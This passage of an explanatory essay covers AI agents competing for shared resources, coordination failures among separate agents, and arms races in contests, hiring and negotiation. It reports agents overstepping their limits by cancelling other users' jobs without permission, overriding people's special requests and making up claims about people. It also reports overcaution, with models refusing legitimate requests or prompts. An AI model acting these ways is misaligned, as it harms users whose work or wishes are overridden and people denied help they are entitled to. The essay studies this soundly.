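| 0 | 62 minutes | 62 minutes | – |
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 62 minutes | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 71 minutes | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 96 minutes | – | 96 minutes |

As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents in the room, they did so 91% of the time. They don't seem to have worked out how many agents there were, since their average guess about the share of AI players was between 63% and 69% in all three kinds of room. Most of them simply stayed on a road that had been fast and left one that had been slow.

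The harm in this game falls on the agents' own users. With 15 agents, the five people without one got to work 18 minutes faster than people in the all-human rooms, and the agents took 18 minutes longer than people in those rooms. In the plumber's inbox, by contrast, people without an agent lost out. A commuter whose agent averages 80 minutes also has a good reason to stop using it, but one who sees only their own trips may not realize that others get to work in 44 minutes.

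Third parties gained here because they could see which road was emptier and use it. Many things that agents book don't allow this kind of switch. If 50 agents fill a restaurant on Tuesday, a couple who have a babysitter only on Tuesday can't use the empty tables on Wednesday.

### A recovered server that nobody shared out

The agents' reaction to the traffic warning made its prediction false. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that correct information can also concentrate demand. In their simulation, 16 agents each have one job to finish before a deadline, and each is instructed to complete its own job. Server B can process two jobs per round. Server A can process six, but it is down for the first two rounds. The status report is two rounds out of date, so it still shows no capacity at A when A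 recovers.

The agents rarely tried A unless they were told it might recover. Adding 69 words about how A's capacity could change reduced missed deadlines by 29 percentage points with GPT-6 Luna and by 36.5 points with Claude Haiku 5.5.

In the last round, nine jobs were left, and the servers could process eight, six on A and two on B. Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine agents a record of a job that had just succeeded on A. With four of the five models they tested (Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5), nearly every agent that answered chose A, so the groups finished about six jobs and left B idle. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B, the smaller server, and their groups finished 4.9 jobs.

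This isn't an equilibrium either, because an agent that chooses A along with eight others has a 6 in 9 chance of getting its job done, and switching to B would make success certain. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the group would have finished 7.40 jobs on average, the most that independent agents with the same probability can achieve. Medium reasoning effort didn't solve the problem for Sol and Opus, nor did telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were still waiting.

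Whether identical choices do damage depends on how tight capacity is. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs waiting, or allowed one more round, the Haiku agents all still chose A, but every job that could be finished was finished. Correlated bookings probably do little harm when a restaurant is half empty or people can easily try again the next day.

### Seven small models and a coin toss

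Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that mixing models worsens collective outcomes when resources are scarce, although one might expect different models to crowd together less than identical ones. Johnson ran seven agents on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, the largest with 410 million parameters. The agents competed for a resource with between one and six places. Each round, a model read how many agents had recently requested the resource and predicted the next number. A program that knew the capacity turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition, a number that set how far it followed the prediction or did the opposite.

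Johnson compared five populations of increasing sophistication. Agents in the simplest made independent random choices. The others added learning, a mixture of models, both together, and finally a mechanism that sorted agents into groups called tribes. A resource was overloaded when more agents requested it than it had places for. The simplest population overloaded the resource least when places were scarce, while the most sophisticated almost never overloaded it when places were plentiful. The switch came when capacity was about half the population, and it appeared again with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but that with five stations it should invest in diverse models that learn.

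The advice for scarce resources doesn't follow from the experiment. Johnson gave each agent in the simplest population a probability of requesting a place equal to capacity divided by population, which is 2/7 for two places and seven agents. The other agents had neither the capacity nor the population size. The comparison therefore shows that independent choices at the correct rate cause few overloads, but not that identical cheap models do. Seven copies of a cheap model would still need the 2/7 probability and would have to randomize separately.

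The crossover also has a simpler explanation. Johnson notes that in the most sophisticated population, around three or four agents request the resource whatever its capacity. That many requests will often overload a resource with two places but seldom one with five. The random agents aim to fill the resource, so with five places they make five requests on average, and by the binomial formula they exceed five in about 36% of rounds. Counting only overloads makes the random agents look worse for this and leaves out the places that the sophisticated agents don't fill.

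Johnson adds that some agents do very well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's prediction and belonged to a tribe won 84% of rounds, even though the resource was overloaded in 92% of them. But under Johnson's scoring, an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource, and most of these wins must have been of that kind. An agent could therefore score well without serving its user, for example by keeping an electric car away from an overloaded charger every night and leaving it uncharged.

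Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with four agents, two places and much larger commercial models. Agents choosing by independent coin toss would overload the resource in 31% of rounds. Small models such as Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 54%, and large ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. They warn that other settings differed between the runs, so model size may not explain the difference. The wording of the prompt seems to matter at least as much. In a related test with three agents and one place, groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and groups of optimistic ones in 89%.

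More capable models may, however, be less influenced by other agents' choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs one after another, using 13 models. Some agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing these counts pulled every model's recommendations away from what it chose on its own, usually much further than in a comparable experiment with people. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result.

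These findings are compatible. In the song experiment, an agent that ignores the others and judges for itself does well. On the two roads or at the charger, an agent has to choose differently from copies that are judging for themselves in the same way, and better judgment may not help. A shopping agent could easily face both problems if it reads a best-seller list and then tries to buy something that is nearly sold out.

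### Different models or random choices

Using different models sometimes reduces agreement a lot. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models that were trying to differ agreed 9% of the time, compared with 27% for pairs of copies. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of mixed models produced a wider range of ideas than groups running a single model, though it covered at most 20 topics and did not study limited resources.

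But models from different companies can also share habits. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked agents to decide whether to take part in an activity that should attract a third of them. Each prompt included an identification code, a long string of random digits. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models read the code as a number and usually took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Given the same codes, these models from two companies made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently. Using a mix of these models would do little to spread demand if they all saw the same booking reference.

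Mixing models from different families also made little difference in teams of agents that talk to one another. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models often have the same blind spots. This result is less relevant to personal agents than the one about identification codes, because personal agents usually don't confer before they book.

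A mix of models can reduce crowding if the models react differently to the particular message they receive. In the server experiment, Haiku always chose server A and Gemini chose server B 68% of the time. If they kept to those rates, a group of six Haiku agents and three Gemini agents would finish about 7.7 of the eight jobs, more than either model managed alone. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, and this mixture would work only because the models' choice rates happen to suit the capacities of the two servers. Small changes in presentation can also reverse which model's agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they read histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse in one of the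 settings. A market with several models therefore has some protection against crowding, but not reliable protection.

The case for random choices is stronger, provided the randomness comes from outside the model. In the experiment with identification codes, groups of four agents that shared a code made a unanimous choice about 90% of the time, compared with around 20% for independent agents. When the prompt told each agent to take part with a probability of one third, independently of the others, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number worked far better, and all three models in that test took part exactly when the number was below one third.

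The server experiment shows most clearly that random numbers help because they differ between agents. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to every prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across the experiment, the two arrangements used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them. Sol chose server A about equally often in both, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. But groups with a common number finished 5.1 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers finished 7.25. In the variance formula, *p* hardly changed and *ρ* fell. Gemini improved similarly, from 5.5 jobs to 7.25.

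Giving each agent a number didn't work for every model. Haiku ignored the numbers and kept choosing A, and Luna barely responded to them. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule that told each agent which server to use for which numbers raised Haiku to 7.46 jobs. A looser rule, which sent agents with low numbers to B and let the rest choose, made Luna's results worse because more than half of the agents with a free choice also went to B. It is probably safer to have ordinary software draw the number and make the choice than to rely on a model to use the number sensibly.

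Randomizing also requires someone to know the right odds. The odds are even for two identical roads, but a diner's agent seldom knows how many other agents want a table. The user also has to be willing to accept the result. A driver loses nothing by tossing a coin between two equally busy roads, and an agent that goes to server B while the others crowd A improves its own chances. But at a restaurant with 25 tables and 50 parties wanting one on Tuesday, randomizing means that half the agents don't try to book. An agent that skips the coin toss and books anyway gets its user a table more often, so agents that faithfully serve their users have no reason to randomize.

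Even when everyone cooperates, random choices waste some capacity, because the number of agents that pick each option varies by chance. With the best independent odds, the agents would fill 7.40 of the eight server slots on average. They can fill all eight reliably only if someone assigns the jobs or they get another round to try again.

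## Separate agents compared with one shared agent

A coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users of a shared resource, could assign the jobs. With nine jobs waiting and room for eight, it could send six to the big server and two to the small one, and tell the last user to wait. But nobody would then have an agent that worked only for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what groups gain or lose when each user has a separate agent instead.

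### Four shared resources

Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models, usually running each scenario at least 20 times. They chose requests that a current model could handle one at a time, so that failures would come from the requests competing. In some teams the agents could message each other, and in others, called silent teams, they couldn't.

In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure usage. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 test runs that executives need for a launch decision on Monday, and Viktor has ten experiments for a paper. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large job that can wait until Friday. The jobs need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's test runs and five of Viktor's experiments would fit, using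 99 million.

However, every job starts automatically. If no agent steps in, all the jobs run at once and use up the budget in a little over five hours, when each is about a third done. This helps explain why silent teams completed only 7% of the value of the best possible plan with Claude Opus 5 and 2% with Claude Sonnet 5.

The clinic setting has between 17 and 52 callers and a full calendar. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone else's routine appointment to another time. In half the scenarios, the facts that make a patient's case urgent are spread across several calls. For example, a man calls only to move next week's blood test. His daughter, calling another agent about her inhaler, mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. The antibiotic can interfere with his blood thinner, so he needs the test today.

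In the third setting, friends or colleagues share a food order or a trip booking, and one of them has a special request that affects the others. For example, Darius, who has celiac disease, asks the team not to spend its $92 budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes will do. In the last setting, four people each want a software fix in a release, but there isn't time to test all four before the deadline.

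The table compares teams whose agents could message each other with a coordinator running on the same model.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best plan | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
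| Group orders and trips: special request kept | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |
| Software release: value of fixes included, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |

The coordinator also did better in the nine group scenarios where the request concerned someone's safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule. In the computing setting, however, Sonnet 5 teams beat their coordinator in 5 of 25 scenarios, and Qwen3.8-max teams beat theirs in 7.

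### Splitting up what the agents know

Part of the coordinator's advantage is that it receives all the information. GPT-5.6 Sol teams were 4 points behind their coordinator when clinic patients gave all the facts in one call, and 36 points behind when the facts were scattered.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this loss among agents with no competing users. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

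Letting agents message one another doesn't necessarily solve this. In the clinic, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for four of the five models, and Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better without it. Agents that couldn't message could still read the shared calendar and one another's patient notes, which may be enough when the notes are good.

Messages can also arrive too late. In the group orders that went through, other agents had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order. But that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, because new messages weren't delivered until the agent finished its current turn. Late messages caused many of the failures but by no means all, since agents that had received the request before ordering still kept it only 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36%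 for those that hadn't.

### Overriding and inventing

In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or paused other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because stopping a low-value job left tokens for a more valuable one. The group score therefore tends to reward this behavior, even though users may find that a stranger's agent has cancelled their work.

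In group orders and trips, at least one agent made a change that went against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, for example by removing a dish the user had asked for. Agents also made up claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A Claude model identified the made-up claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against human ones. They also couldn't establish that these changes or made-up claims caused the poor results.

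### When someone else could act

Agents in the large computing teams most often failed by doing nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. The larger teams had different jobs and budgets, so size may not explain the whole drop, but we would expect such a drop if each agent left the problem to the others.

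Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in 1968 that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others could help too. Game theorists have a simple model of it, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* agents each gain *b* if at least one of them sorts out a shared problem, and whoever does so pays a cost *c*. If each agent stays out with probability *q*, acting and waiting are equally good when

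*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*,

because the left side is the chance that none of the others acts. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, each of 4 agents acts with a probability of 42% in this equilibrium, and each of 16 acts with a probability of only 10%. The chance that nobody acts rises from 12% to 18%, even though there are four times as many agents who could. The language models may not have reasoned this way, and some may simply not have noticed that the budget was running out. But the model shows that perfectly sensible agents can leave a shared problem unsolved.

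In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for diffusion of responsibility among agents that all worked toward the same goal. This makes their agents unlike personal ones, but it also means competing loyalties can't explain the result. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents couldn't meet both goals.

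Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for two others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix the problem. Many kept to their own module even when they could see that the whole program was unsafe.

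Across all five models, all made by Anthropic, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. However, the researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

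Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't reliably help. Each agent can still assume that another will run the test. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

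### Repairing a team

Paliskara and colleagues tried similar remedies for agents with different users. In the computing setting, they added a lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better at every size. With a further instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, these teams also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers told the lead to put the budget where it would do the most good, but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

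A lead with no guidance could lower a team's score. In the hardest software-release scenario, adding one reduced the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% of the best plan, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. These teams lacked a ranking of the fixes. For any two fixes that made it into the release, a team put the more valuable one first between 19% and 49% of the time, depending on the model and scenario. A random order would do so half the time. When Paliskara and colleagues gave a lead and all the agents the release manager's order of priority, and had the lead drop the last fix immediately, teams averaged 97% with both models. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order. These results come from only about five runs per scenario, and the coordinator was never given the order.

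In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues changed only the agents' instructions. The best set required agents to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information about a patient from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. The Sonnet 5 team's rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, above its coordinator's 74.2%.

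The instructions addressed what had gone wrong. Opus 5 agents had missed urgent patients mostly by booking them for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all of them by the end of the run in 80% of those missed cases, but no agent acted on them.

The coordinator didn't get the extra instructions and might have improved with them too, so the results don't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator at running a clinic. On the other hand, Paliskara and colleagues picked clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which may have favored the coordinator in the original comparison. The agents' prompts also described them as staff at the clinic's desks, which made them closer to receptionists than to personal agents. People's own agents might be less likely to give up an appointment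 for a stranger.

Instructions helped less with group orders. House rules raised the share of special requests that teams kept from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' results. One rule for food orders was that agents should not change another person's items without approval from that person's agent. Across orders and trips, agents still made more than 90% of the changes to other people's items that went against the special request before receiving any message from the other person's agent.

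A check built into the ordering system worked better than letting only a lead place the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent placing the order had read its messages. The request survived in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 62% of Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the orders without changes.

Much of the loss therefore came from missing procedures and having no one in charge, and people can fix both while keeping separate agents. Agents that only need to spread out may not need a lead, since using different random numbers improved the allocation of server jobs in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. But someone still has to write the procedure or name the lead, and strangers' agents that meet in an inbox or on a booking site have no common manager to do it.

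### What a coordinator has to know and decide

A coordinator depends on the information it gets, and people may not want to share all of it. For example, the calendar entry that blocks a meeting might be a job interview or a medical appointment. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents with private calendars arranged a series of meetings by exchanging messages. It was always possible to schedule every meeting, and the agents scheduled between 77% and 93% of them, depending on the model and how inconvenient it was to move existing appointments. The agents didn't need to reveal why a time was blocked, but when they said too little, the others lacked the information they needed to share the inconvenience fairly.

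Current models also have difficulty serving several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as shared assistants. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in following instructions fell from 94.2% to 86.8% when users' instructions conflicted, even though a ranking of the users determined whose instruction took priority. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping private information from unauthorized users fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the information, so it protected private information partly by refusing legitimate requests. The best model arranged a valid meeting in 80.1% of cases, but this result isn't comparable with the one from separate calendars because the tasks were different.

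Even a flawless coordinator would have to decide whose request gives way. Finishing Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's leaves Omar and Rosa with nothing, and a group score doesn't measure whether that is fair to them. Three of the four settings are scored on the group's result, while the group orders are scored on whether one particular person gets what they asked for. A different measure could favor a different arrangement. Yang and colleagues argue that a shared agent's authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, and that users should be able to contest its decisions. They warn that without a rule for conflicts, a model may favor whoever words a request most assertively.

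The experiments also make the coordinator's job easier by having users describe their needs honestly. Rosa volunteers that Friday is fine, and Omar offers to drop as many checks as necessary. If a coordinator gave tokens to whoever sounded most urgent, Rosa would do better not to mention Friday. She and every other user could also have personal agents write the strongest possible case for running their own jobs tonight.

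## Arms races between users' agents

If every researcher sharing the overnight budget of 100 million tokens has a personal agent argue their case, the budget doesn't grow. One person's jobs can move up the priority list only if someone else's move down. If the agents argue equally well, the list ends up much the same as it would have without them, but everyone has spent resources on the arguing.

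An arms race is a contest in which each side does more to stay ahead and the increases largely cancel out. Economists call this positional competition, because what matters is how much each person does compared with the others. An applicant who spends an evening on a cover letter hurts other applicants only by ranking above them. Congestion is different because it uses up something other people need, as when one diner holds three tables. The two problems can occur together, as they did in the plumber's inbox, where sending more messages both improved a user's chances and filled up the plumber's day.

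### How much a contest uses up

The standard model of a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. A rival who spends *x* while the others together spend *S* can expect to gain

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by about *S*/(*x* + *S*)². Rivals therefore keep spending until *V* · *S*/(*x* + *S*)² falls to 1. If there are *n* identical rivals, then *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and each of them spends

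*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

When ten rivals compete for a $100 prize, each spends $9, for a total of $90. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, which is worth $10, and so comes out $1 ahead on average. If they drew lots instead, each would come out $10 ahead on average. But no rival gains by pulling out alone, because one who spends nothing has no chance of winning.

Total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, so two rivals use up half the prize and fifty use up 98% of it. In this model, everyone chooses at the same time. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten rivals use up nearly the whole prize when they move one after another. Agents that can watch and respond to competing bids may make more contests work like this.

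Now suppose agents cut everyone's cost of effort to a tenth. The prize and the number of rivals haven't changed, so each rival still spends $9, which buys ten times as much effort. Whoever judges the contest then has ten times as much to read.

Agents could also increase the spending, because they don't get tired as people do. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) discusses a version of the contest in which *e* units of effort cost *e* to the power *γ*. If *γ* is above 1, each further hour of work costs more than the last, and the total costs of *n* rivals equal (*n* − 1)/(*γn*) of the prize. For ten people with *γ* = 2, this is 45%. If they hand the work to agents for which every hour costs the same, *γ* is 1 and the share rises to 90%.

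A more exacting judge also leads rivals to spend more. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) analyzes contests in which the chance of winning depends on spending raised to a power *τ*, so a higher *τ* makes the bigger spender more certain to win. Two rivals together spend half the prize's value when *τ* is 1 and all of it when *τ* is 2. Applicants may therefore put more into their letters if an employer who used to skim them starts using software to rank them precisely.

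### When only some people have an agent

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the solution for rivals who value the prize differently. The same formula works for unequal access to agents, because halving the cost of someone's effort affects their choices the same way as doubling the prize for them. The table applies the formula to the ten rivals for $100, some of whom have an agent that halves their cost of effort.

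| Rivals with an agent | Average gain for each of them | Average gain for each of the others | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $1.00 | $90 |
| 1 | $27.70 | $0.28 | $70 |
| 2 | $25.00 | $0 | $50 |
| 5 | $4.00 | $0 | $80 |
| 10 | $1.00 | – | $90 |

In a contest among ten people, the first to get an agent wins more than half the time. Once two people have agents, the other eight do best not to compete. Total spending then falls because most people have given up, so a contest can become less wasteful while becoming more unfair.

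Anyone without an agent still gains by getting one, until all ten have one. Their average gain is then back to $1, but they make twice as much effort as before. If the agent costs 50 cents per contest, each of them keeps only 50 cents, but dropping the agent would leave them with nothing. Real people don't calculate this finely, and the agent that halves the cost of effort is invented. But the first user would gain more than users eventually do even if the numbers were somewhat different.

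### Cover letters that took effort to write

In Tullock's contest, nobody learns anything from the contestants' effort. A job application can be more useful, because the employer may learn from it who is good at the job. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, if able applicants find it easier to write a well-tailored letter, they will write better letters than others find worthwhile, and employers can use the letters to identify the able applicants.

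Frankel and Kartik calculate how much of the benefit applicants lose by sending such signals. In their main case, the fraction is

*β*/(*β* + *σ*),

where *β* measures how steeply rewards rise with the ability that employers see in an applicant, and *σ* measures how quickly the cost of signaling falls as ability rises. In the textbook example both are 1, and signaling uses up half the benefit. The general difficulty of writing letters doesn't appear in the formula. If letters become easier for everyone by the same factor, applicants write better ones until they bear the same cost as before.

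However, AI tools may help weak writers more than strong ones, which lowers *σ*. If *σ* falls from 1 to 1/4, able applicants have to give up 80% of the benefit to stand out. Employers may instead stop relying on letters.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers came to rely less on how well an application was tailored to the job. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how well each application responded to the job. Before ChatGPT came out, applicants who spent longer on an application got higher scores and were more likely to finish the job successfully if hired. Employers valued a score one standard deviation higher as much as a $26 reduction in the applicant's price, on jobs paying between $30 and $250. After March 2024, this fell to about $15. Among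 applications written with the site's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones had typically taken less time.

Applicants as a group don't seem to have saved any time. The average application took 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT and 1.08 minutes in 2024, but the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Multiplying these gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before and 68 minutes afterwards. These totals are rough because many applications have no usable timing, and the number of applicants might have grown even without AI. Still, the increase fits the prediction that when applying gets easier, people apply more instead of saving time. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate and, by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, considered about 17 applications for each job instead of 12, so they probably never looked at most of the 34 additional applications.

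Galdin and Silbert also simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if letters carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers' gains fell by 4%, employers gained slightly because they paid lower wages, and the total fell by only 1%. Nobody has observed hiring shifts of this size in real markets, and letters still carried some information in 2024.

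A small loss is plausible, because signaling uses a lot of resources even when it works. Frankel and Kartik compare a market with signals to one where employers treat all workers as average. When rewards rise with the square of ability and signaling uses up half the benefit, the signals are worth having only if the standard deviation of workers' ability is larger than its average. If workers differ less than this, workers and employers would be better off in total without the letters, though the ablest workers would lose.

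### How employers respond

When Freelancer.com launched its AI writing tool in April 2023, employers adjusted within a month. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from before and after the launch in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. The link between a well-tailored letter and a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%, while the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, based on past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22%.

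Tailoring lost value even in applications written without the tool, where its link with callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% in applications that used it. Employers couldn't directly tell which letters came from the tool, so they discounted all of them. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who wrote their own letters lost part of the value of their work because others used the tool.

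Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs that employers filled, or the share that workers completed. This is reassuring, but the data cover only about five months after the launch, on a site that displays every worker's reviews. Newcomers have no reviews for employers to rely on. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) discusses a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a firm relies more on experience when applications become less informative, and may then reject inexperienced people who would have been good at the job.

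Employers can also look for new signals, such as live interviews, which are harder to fake than letters, at least until applicants can have an agent answer for them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews a large field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, who randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with an AI voice system or with a person. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work, and 18% more likely to stay at least a month. People made the final hiring decisions in both groups. The experiment covered one provider and one kind of job, so other employers may not do as well.

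### Unequal models in hiring

If employers use AI to rank letters, an applicant's choice of writing model can matter too. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the applications. Applications written by the two small models that people can run free on a laptop received the lowest scores.

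To test whether this could change who gets shortlisted, Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference between the models. Roughly two more lost theirs even when everyone used the same model, which Pagan and colleagues attribute to noise in the scoring.

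The disadvantage may be smaller in practice, because people who can't pay for AI can usually use a free chatbot instead of running a small model themselves. Newer models also didn't always write better-received letters. GPT-4o-mini did much better than its successor, GPT-5-mini, when the AI evaluators saw only the letters, but GPT-5-mini came out ahead when they also saw the CVs. Several evaluators gave higher scores to letters written by their own model, so applicants might gain more by guessing which model the employer uses than by paying for the most expensive one. The candidates in this experiment hadn't chosen the jobs, and nobody compared the AI's judgments of which candidates were stronger with those of human recruiters.

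### Negotiating with another person's agent

In a negotiation, the rival is the other party. Zhu and colleagues, in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), had language models bargain with one another over consumer goods and found that different models got significantly different results for their users. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

When two users' agents bargain, a better deal for one user is mostly a worse deal for the other, so money spent on stronger agents can be wasted. Suppose a stronger model costs $5 and improves the price its user gets by $10. The buyer gains by upgrading, and then the seller gains by upgrading too. The price ends up where it started, and both are $5 poorer. Hadfield and Koh observe that an agent's value to its user can depend on which agents other people have bought. This benefits a company that can sell an upgrade to one side and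 then a matching upgrade to the other.

Users can also have their agents bargain harder without paying for a better model. Hadfield and Koh draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. A human negotiator with exactly the right attitude is hard to find, but users could in principle set an agent's goals however they like.

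If a bicycle is worth $100 to its owner and $200 to a buyer, selling it creates $100 of value. Two flexible agents split this equally. A stubborn agent gets $70 of it from a flexible one, while two stubborn agents never reach a deal. Each user therefore does best by choosing the opposite of the other's setting. If users can't see each other's settings, there is an equilibrium in which each makes their agent stubborn 40% of the time. Then 16% of these mutually beneficial sales fail, and each user gains $42 on average, instead of the $50 they would get if both agents were flexible. Hadfield and Koh warn that choosing agents' goals in this way could become a race to the bottom that destroys some of the value of trading.

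Speed can matter more than toughness or quality. In the *Magentic Marketplace* simulation, all the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. Businesses in such a market would gain more from spending money on faster responses than on improving what they sell. This race should be easier to stop than the bicycle owners' race, because an agent that waits to compare several offers serves its own user better and gives businesses less reason to hurry.

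### A race measured in milliseconds

Financial traders have been racing one another with computers for much longer. A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. When the price moves in Chicago, the first trader to buy or sell in New York at the old price makes a nearly certain profit. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two markets, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

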